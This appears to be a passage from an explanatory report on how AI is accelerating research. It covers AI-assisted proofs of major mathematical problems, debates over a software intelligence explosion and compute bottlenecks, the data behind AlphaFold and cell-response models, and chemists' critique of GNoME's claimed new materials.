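Outsiders have handled later claims similarly. In October OpenAI said it had proved half of another Clay problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the proof's approximately one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

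On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Reports conflict on how much outsiders have checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team has yet confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, though James Maynard of Oxford is 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof is correct. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes fluid equations can break down with no outside force. Outsiders have not checked that proof, which depends on a numerical certificate that the pair have yet to release.

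### What is still slow

Finding and formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took about 105 hours. Mathematicians had been trying to follow it for 51 days, nearly twelve times as long, when leading members of the field met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, but he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

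Refereeing has the same problem on a larger scale. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts, all close to his specialty. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, and that Lean had verified just one. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have shortened the queue, but someone would still have had to compare each formal statement with the original problem and decide whether the result was new.

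Buzzard's seven out of thirty also suggests that choosing questions is still hard. People supplied the questions in all the prominent cases. OpenAI posed the 4,000 problems, and it turned to the Clay problems after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. In the Riemann work, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. This resembles what the mathematician Terence Tao calls "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts of large collaborations and AI does most of the technical work. OpenAI's summer results reminded Willison (2026) of Tao's idea.

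AI may speed up work on a problem more when people have already found an approach to it. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was delayed by a shortage of skilled labour, which AI can supply in bulk. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Nobody knows yet whether AI systems can find such starting points themselves.

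These delays aren't physical bottlenecks. An AI could rewrite an unreadable proof or compare a paper with its Lean code. When Bastounis and colleagues raised their doubts about the lemma with GPT-6 Astra, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes. Mathematics could also advance without waiting for people to catch up if AI systems build on one another's checked theorems. The withdrawn manuscripts show the danger of doing this without formal proofs, since one wrong sign invalidated three papers. Human understanding is a bottleneck mainly if people have to use the result, or if the point of mathematics is for people to understand it, as many mathematicians believe.

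### How much technology follows

Faster mathematics leads most directly to technology in software verification, where the theorem is that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and a proof assistant checks the proof. Programmers have already done this for a few critical systems, such as the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, but the proofs took so much expert labour that most software has none. If proofs took less labour, more software could be verified without any laboratory work. The specification would then become the weak point, as the statement was in the student's theorem, because a braking system proven to meet a wrong specification could still be unsafe.

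Better algorithms can also go straight into use, although many mathematical improvements are small. AlphaEvolve's method uses 48 multiplications instead of 49, a reduction of only 2 per cent. Applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, it would save about 12 per cent of the multiplications for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, since (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88. Running time could fall by less, or not at all, because computers also spend time on additions and on moving data. FunSearch's new rules for packing items into bins may be more immediately useful for fitting jobs onto machines.

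In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. If the disproof is correct, faster methods exist in principle for a wide range of problems. These methods may still be slower than existing programs on any input of practical size, and OpenAI says only that the result "re-opens questions" about speed.

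A theorem could have its most sudden effect in cryptography. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the subjects of OpenAI's results. Many of the encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on lattice problems, and they are safe only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve those problems. Someone who found one could program the attack almost at once, while replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations would take years, so faster mathematics may well help attackers before defenders.

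The most famous results could have the least practical effect. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match their measurements, and Witten doubts that the proof will change how they work. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone willing to rely on it has been able to use them for years. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations every day. Buckmaster hopes that a deeper understanding of the equations would lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. Researchers would first have to extract that understanding from the proofs, and engineers would then have to test the models against real flows.

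## Do software and AI research escape physical limits?

A programmer can usually test an idea within minutes by running the program. Software research therefore needs almost none of the physical experiments that slow down biology, so, like mathematics, it should be among the fields that automated research speeds up most. AI research is a branch of software, but many of its experiments involve training and running large models, which takes data centres full of chips, electricity to power them, and sometimes months.

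### More code than releases

Even ordinary software has bottlenecks, although they aren't physical. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much work lies outside coding. If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases came only 1.3 times as fast, the speedup didn't affect about 64 per cent of the time originally needed for a release. This is only an illustration, since more activity isn't the same as faster work, and the 2.8 figure (a 180 per cent increase) is the top of a range. Still, faster coding does little to speed up deciding what is worth building, reviewing the code or finding users.

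Some of the extra code may also not be good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a shared program, would not be accepted into the main version even though they pass SWE-bench, an automatically scored test of AI coding. Automatic tests have the same weakness as the student's theorem about the largest number, because they check only what somebody thought to write down.

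### The software feedback loop

AI research differs from research in other fields because its product can do more of the same research. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those AI researchers can then look for further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this loop could keep accelerating after AI has taken over all AI research, even with no new hardware.

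Forethought explains the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. But if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows.

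The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In Forethought's model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

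In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others put their names to a paper on the same question, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. By its calculation, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The paper isn't independent of Forethought's, since Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth worked on both.

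The estimates of *r* are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when researchers often duplicate one another's work. A likelier explanation is that the supply of chips grew over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the additional chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias *r* upwards. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and nothing else in the calculation changed, *r* would be 0.99, and progress wouldn't accelerate.

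*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) doesn't assume full automation. In its model, both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip must grow quickly enough. If only the work per chip grows, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only the share of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

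Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. He cautions that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training, so it covers only whether AI can replace human thinking fast enough.

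### The compute objection

AI researchers often have to test an idea to learn whether it works, and testing takes computing power. Adding a million automated researchers doesn't add any chips, and the factories that make chips take years to build. Automated researchers also take up chips that could be training test models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, but only if all its capacity for running models went to research.

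Davidson (2025) makes the objection precise in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He uses the same kind of average as Jones, with thinking and compute as the two inputs, and holds compute fixed while thinking grows without limit. With equal weights, the pace of progress has a ceiling that depends only on the bottleneck parameter θ (Davidson's ρ).

| θ | Fastest possible progress with today's compute |
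|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.5 | 4× |
| −0.4 | about 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no ceiling |

At θ = −1 the ceiling is 2×, compared with 4× in Jones's formula, because a laboratory can't use its savings to enlarge a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI, which raised the objection, used a θ of about −0.4 from studies of American manufacturing. Davidson says economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15.

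He doubts that any of these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, while automation could multiply the number of researchers by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

His main reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Other improvements, such as better prompts or software around a model, need little compute to test.

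Making experiments cheaper does not remove the bottleneck, however, if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. An algorithm that halves the cost of an experiment also lets a company train a model twice as large for the same money, and the next experiment must then be twice as large too. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu suggesting that a software-only explosion is impossible under this assumption, but say nobody knows whether the assumption is true.

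Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can now run fewer experiments near that size than ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on near-frontier experiments alone. It is weaker evidence about whether progress would continue without new chips, because the total compute available for experiments was also growing enormously, by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years according to a commenter on Davidson's essay.

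An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. The company restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 per cent, but experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

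In response to this objection, Forethought lowers its best guess for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite the compute bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion as software improvements within a year that are equivalent to having at least 100,000 times as much training compute. A smaller acceleration is presumably much more likely, and would still matter a great deal to other fields.

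### Training runs and parallel work

More chips wouldn't remove every delay. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and if each model helps to design the next, the runs have to happen one after another. At three months each, only four generations fit into a year. Compressing ten years of progress into that year would require two and a half years' worth from each generation.

Forethought answers that companies could accept smaller increases in model size to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next model effectively ten times larger and train it in a third of the time. It could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, which can take much less time. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

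Many models treat improvement as continuous, which lets capability reach infinity on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if improvement comes in separate rounds, this is impossible unless the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough, however much each round adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time can be brought arbitrarily close to zero. But a minimum round time doesn't rule out faster-than-exponential growth, so his result is mainly a reason to distrust forecasts that depend on the final moments before a singularity.

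Running more experiments in parallel has limits too, even when every experiment happens inside a computer. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that many computations inside a training run must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips therefore increase throughput, the number of runs, but only technical advances such as faster chips reduce latency, the time each run takes.

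A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one model can share code and results instantly, which should make them easier to organise than people, but they also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell argues that the methods for dividing up research have to improve as the number of researchers grows. If these methods improve too slowly, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. He proposes giving the same problem to increasingly large groups of AI agents to see when extra agents stop helping. This experiment could be run before research is fully automated.

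### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent in March. "Leads" means that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Tadepalli, the company built the index behind these figures by dividing staff work into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the time people spent on each and rated by how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

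If tasks that make up 26 per cent of staff time took no time, and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35×. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller, because staff time leaves out the time projects spend waiting, much of it for chips.

Anthropic gave a cautious estimate of its overall pace in the spring, saying that doubling overall progress would require a boost to staff productivity "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) disputes this. It guesses that making researchers' labour about five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and that a fortyfold boost would do far more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised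 the staff survey behind an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Later figures are higher. METR has since examined Anthropic from the inside and, according to Globaïa, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October. If that account is accurate, AI research has already sped up noticeably. The account doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's estimate, which came months earlier and concerned overall progress.

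OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. OpenAI's researchers each run more experiments than before, but they also have much more compute.

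None of this shows a self-sustaining loop. According to Chan and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) judges that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures and is too thin for forecasting.

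### What faster AI research would do for other fields

Digital fields are less constrained than physical ones, but they still have limits. The limits on ordinary software development are mostly human, and people can change how they work or hand over more decisions. AI research also requires chips and training runs, so its pace depends partly on factories and power stations.

Progress in AI research also benefits every other field by supplying better researchers. But where physical steps take up most of a project's time, still faster thinking would save little, by Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI may not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In such fields, a software explosion would matter mainly if much better reasoning let researchers skip experiments or design quicker ones.

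## Do large curated datasets predict which sciences AI changes first?

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI letting researchers skip an experiment. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and it learned to do so from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring and storing in one public archive. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Airalogy* that a lack of good data is the main reason only about 8 per cent of research papers used AI methods, though they also have a platform for recording laboratory data to promote. Successes like AlphaFold are weak evidence that AI will next transform whichever sciences have large, well-kept datasets. A better test is a field with a lot of data where AI has struggled anyway, such as predicting how cells respond to genetic changes.

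### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), whose curators check each entry and store it in a common format. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to the 2022 review *Protein Data Bank*. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by 30 April 2018. In October 2018, *Analysis of impact metrics for the Protein Data Bank* put the total at more than 140,000. Other counts range from about 100,000 to 170,000, partly because many entries repeat the same protein and partly because the archive kept growing.

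RCSB PDB, the American branch of the Protein Data Bank, estimates in *Impact* that measuring every structure in the archive again would cost more than $20 billion, or $12 billion for the structures it held in 2017, assuming $100,000 per structure. AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days to train, using data collected over 47 years.

CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests methods for predicting protein structures. Its organisers obtain structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, give teams only the amino-acid sequences, and compare their predictions with the measured structures. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

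The archive, a clear target and the contest mattered together. During training, the program predicts a protein's shape, compares it with the measured positions of the atoms, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. The archive supplies the measured positions, and the error is easy to define because most proteins have one main stable shape. But a program can score well on known proteins by memorising them, and its designers can mislead themselves by adjusting it until it scores well. The CASP contest prevented this by testing programs on proteins whose measured shapes were not yet public.

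All three were in place long before the breakthrough. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Demis Hassabis (2024) noted that the field made little progress for a decade before the first AlphaFold entered the contest in 2018. Someone who looked only at the dataset in 2006 might have picked protein structure as a promising problem, but would not have known that the solution was fourteen years away.

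A count of measured structures would also have missed half of the data AlphaFold 2 used. The program compares each protein with related ones from a database covering about 2.2 billion sequences, most of them with no known shape. When two positions in a protein chain touch, mutations at them often occur together, so the comparison gives clues about which positions are close. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. The sequences in the database came from the boom in cheap genome sequencing, which was done for other purposes.

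### Hassabis's criteria and the weather

Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, looks for three features in a problem, which Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*:

- a huge space of possible answers, too large to search by trying them all;
- a clear objective to maximise or minimise;
- enough data to learn which answers are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more, and ideally both.

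Proteins fit the criteria well. An average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ conceivable shapes, folding tends to minimise its free energy, and Hassabis calls the 150,000 or so known structures "just about enough data". But a simulator can meet the third criterion in place of data. DeepMind's Go program learned by playing against itself, because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check any number of new attempts. So even on Hassabis's account, a large existing dataset isn't necessary. His criteria also come mostly from problems that DeepMind chose and solved. Problems that fit the criteria but that nobody has solved would be a harder test.

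Weather forecasting is a second AI success built on a long record of data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has produced a reanalysis, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather back to 1940 that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between observations. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of this reanalysis, and in 2023 the model beat the centre's leading physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of the quantities compared. The centre began running its own machine-learning model alongside the physical one in February 2025.

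Forecasters have an even better test than CASP, because every forecast is blind and can be checked within days. Weather forecasting also shows that data and simulators aren't really alternatives. A physical simulator helped make the reanalysis, and the machine-learning models still start from an estimate of today's weather that the centre produces with its physical model.

### Predicting how cells respond

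To study what genes do, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up in many cells and measure the activity of thousands of other genes. Researchers train programs on these experiments to predict the effect of changing a gene, or a pair of genes, that nobody has tested. Accurate predictions would be a step towards what Hassabis calls a virtual cell, a simulation in which biologists could explore ideas, using the laboratory only to check them.

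In *Nature Methods* in 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared deep-learning models that predict how changing genes affects the activity of other genes with deliberately simple alternatives. For pairs of genes, one alternative adds the two separate effects. If changing gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and changing gene B lowers it by 1, it predicts a rise of 1 from changing both. None of the deep models did better than this, although several had first trained on data from millions of cells. For single genes that were missing from the training data, a linear model could match or beat them, according to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026). In an earlier comparison, *PerturBench* (2024), some deep models did better on gene pairs, but the linear model was close enough to suggest that most pairs of effects simply add up.

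Newer models have produced mixed results. *STRAND* (2026) introduces a model that reads the DNA sequence around a gene. On one measure, it scored between 7.11 and 7.23, while a linear model scored 5.0, the chance level, in every cell type. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) also reports a new model that beats several simple methods, but finds that existing foundation models keep little information about particular genetic changes. In November, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reported that a trivial linear method still beat every deep model tested on a widely used dataset. *How Far Can Linear Go?* describes another linear method that beat three prominent deep models, GEARS, scGPT and State, on cell lines missing from the training data.

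Papers that introduce a model, including a linear one, usually report that it outperforms others. Still, it's striking that such simple methods remain competitive, which they did not for proteins after 2020.

The reason can't be a shortage of measured cells. Tahoe-100M, a dataset released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, and State was trained partly on it. But those cells received only about 1,100 different drug treatments, which makes about 55,000 combinations of treatment and cell line, with an average of some 1,800 cells each. Measuring more cells under the same conditions reduces noise but reveals little about untested genes or drugs.

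### Quantity, coverage and the score

Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, tested the quantity of training data separately from its coverage by rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and retraining it on parts of its data. Some runs used a random sample of protein chains, while others left out whole families of shapes. The scores below measure how well the predicted distances between nearby parts of a protein match the real ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

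| Training data | Chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | just over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of the shape families | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the shape families | about 2,000 | 0.57 |

A random sample of 1,000 chains gave better results than 2,000 chains from a narrow range of shapes, so variety mattered more than quantity. More than nine tenths of the archive added very little on this measure, though it added more on finer details, such as rare structural elements. The program's design also mattered a great deal. Even when trained on 1,000 chains, the program slightly outscored the first AlphaFold, which had trained on more than 100,000, though the two were tested on different sets of proteins.

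The PDB already held 10,000 structures in 1999, though many were near-duplicates, so the number of measured structures was probably not what held the field back for the next twenty years. Nobody in 1999 had the computing power, the billions of related sequences or the right network design.

Gaps in the training data still affect AlphaFold 2's predictions. Some proteins switch between two stable shapes, and AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* checked the proteins in its dataset and found that both shapes had probably been in the training data. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, followed this up using a version of the network trained on fewer structures. If these papers are right, AlphaFold 2 can't reliably predict second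 shapes that no experimenter has seen.

Coverage can't be the whole problem for cells either. *The Delta Gap* describes a test that predicts the response to an untested gene by copying the responses to the most similar tested genes. The score was 0.211 when the deep model GEARS picked the similar genes, and 0.592 when they were picked using the true response. Using the true response inflates the second score, but the existing data still seem to hold a good deal of information that the models fail to use.

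A more basic difference may lie in what each dataset records. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so AlphaFold's input contains most of the information needed to predict it. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold was much less accurate on parts of proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other chains, which aren't in the input. By contrast, a cell's response to a genetic change depends on the type of cell, what the cell was doing beforehand, and how long the experimenters waited. Measuring the response also destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare different cells instead of the same cell before and after.

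Cell biologists also lack an agreed score, which makes progress hard to see. Most genes barely react to any one change, so a program can closely match a cell's overall gene activity by predicting that nothing happens. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) includes this prediction, called "NoPerturb", among the methods it compares. *The Delta Gap* argues that researchers should score the predicted changes instead, and by that measure the problem looks far harder. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started a yearly CASP-inspired contest for cell models. The contest should help settle which methods work, but it can't add information that the experiments never recorded.

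So the size of a dataset is a poor predictor of which sciences AI will change first. A much better predictor, at least of which prediction tasks AI will solve early, is whether the dataset covers the range of cases and records what the answer depends on. But researchers may not know whether it does until a model succeeds or fails.

### Doing without decades of data

A good simulator can replace measurements, but many sciences don't have one. Biologists tried for years to predict protein shapes from physics. According to Jumper and colleagues, these predictions were very difficult even for medium-sized proteins, because the simulations needed too much computing and the physical models weren't accurate enough. Materials scientists have large databases of computed crystals, but someone still has to make each crystal.

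A deliberate campaign could also build a dataset much faster than the PDB grew. One protein measurement rarely has to wait for another, so enough laboratories working at once might determine 10,000 structures in a few years. At $100,000 each, those would cost about $1 billion. This estimate is optimistic, since laboratories in 1971 didn't have today's instruments and Ahdritz and colleagues drew their random 10,000 from an archive that already covered most kinds of shape. Still, fields without an old archive may not need to wait 47 years for one if someone pays. RNA is a possible candidate, since the PDB had only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues counted.

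General reasoning models could help most with curating data. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)*, credit AI's breakthroughs in those sciences to data that researchers often spent decades collecting and organising. A language model can read thousands of old laboratory notes and put them in one format. It could also pick which measurements to take next to fill gaps in the data. Yang and colleagues illustrate the limits of this help with an invented drug-test entry that reads "C: HeLa, D: Compound A, I: 45". A capable model could guess that "I" means inhibition, but it can't recover the dose, which the researcher never wrote down.

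### When solving the task doesn't speed up the field

Before AlphaFold, experimentally determined structures covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind later predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins in a year, an enormous speedup for this one task.

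Structural biologists still run experiments. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes how they use the predictions to speed up their measurements and continue to compare the predictions with those measurements. AlphaFold 2 also predicts a static structure, while much of biology depends on how proteins move and interact. Drug developers gain even less. By Amdahl's law, saving even a full year on finding a target's shape would make a ten-year project only 1.11 times as fast.

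Models can also predict something other than what people need to know. A doctor with a diseased cell wants to know which change would make it healthy, but most cell models predict what a given change will do. *How Far Can Linear Go?* cites a benchmark in which three models built to predict the effects of changes did little better than chance at identifying which genetic change had caused a response. Farmers and airlines, by contrast, can use a weather forecast directly, so a better one is useful the same day.

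## What became of the claim that AI had found millions of new materials?

Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had found 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. Finding a single new stable crystal can take months of experiments, so the list seemed to save a lot of time. But before a predicted crystal can go into a product such as a battery, someone has to make it, confirm that it matches the prediction, find a use for it and learn to produce it in bulk.

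Chemists who examined the list found far less novelty than the title implied. A robotic laboratory had seemed to turn such predictions into new substances quickly, but its team has since clarified that the substances weren't necessarily new to science.

### What GNoME calculated

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by regrouping into other substances. Researchers estimate a proposed crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. They compare it with the lowest energy the same atoms could have in any combination of known substances. The convex hull is a graph of this lowest energy for every possible mix of elements. A crystal above the hull tends to break down into other substances, though this can take a very long time. Diamond, for example, is slightly above the hull because graphite has a lower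 energy.

Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom relative to the pure elements. A mixture of AB and pure A with the same overall composition as a proposed compound, A₃B, would have an energy of −200. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −230, it is 30 below the hull and should be stable. A second proposed compound, A₂B, has an energy of −275, which is also below the original hull. But once A₃B is included, a mixture of A₃B and AB can reach −287, so A₂B should no longer be stable.

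| Compound | Its energy | Old hull | New hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| A₃B | −230 | −200 | −230 |
| A₂B | −275 | −267 | −287 |

So both candidates are below the old hull, but only A₃B is on the new one. GNoME's two totals differ for the same reason. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures below the earlier hull, but only 381,000 were on the updated hull because the new structures also competed with one another. Later discoveries may displace some of the 381,000, just as GNoME's displaced at least 5,000 older entries.

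GNoME generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies, DFT checked the most promising, and the results went back into training the network. After six rounds, more than 80 per cent of the structures the network selected passed the check, up from less than 6 per cent. DFT checks candidates here as a proof assistant checks proofs in mathematics, and the whole loop runs on computers, so it could go very fast. Unlike a proof assistant, though, DFT can be wrong. Merchant and colleagues used a more accurate version of DFT to recheck the crystals made of two or three elements, and 84 per cent still came out as stable.

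They also found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. That is about one in 500 of the stable crystals, but it isn't a success rate, because hardly anyone had tried to make the others. In August 2024 Google DeepMind enlarged the public list to more than 520,000. Much of the growth came from loosening the cut-off to include everything within 1 meV per atom of the hull.

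### What chemists found on the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri asked whether the listed compounds were new, credible and useful. Both are experimental chemists with decades of experience finding new compounds.

Some entries could hardly be useful. More than 18,000 of the 384,870 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived kind of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups together make up about 11 per cent of the list.

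The more serious problem was disorder. Atoms of terbium and samarium are nearly the same size and carry the same charge in compounds, so in a hot furnace they mix at random over the same positions in a crystal. DFT calculations normally assume absolute zero and give every atom a definite position. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, therefore has terbium and samarium in separate positions, which makes its structure look new. But the two would almost certainly mix, giving the same structure as the known crystal La₂SeO₂.

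This kind of false order lowers a crystal's symmetry, so it changes how often each symmetry type appears on the list. The four most common types on the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for about a third of the entries. Among measured inorganic crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1 per cent of the crystals. This comparison is the best evidence that the problem is widespread, because it uses every entry and not just examples the critics picked.

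Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure type. The sample is so small that, even if a quarter of the list had new structure types, all ten entries would still have known ones about 6 per cent of the time. A material with a known structure type but different elements can also be a new compound, and sometimes a useful one.

Cheetham and Seshadri argued that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, and nobody had shown that for any of the 384,870. Merchant and colleagues had picked out 528 compounds as promising conductors of lithium ions, which solid-state batteries need. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that these compounds contain the kind of negative ions that let lithium move easily but usually break down too readily for use in a battery.

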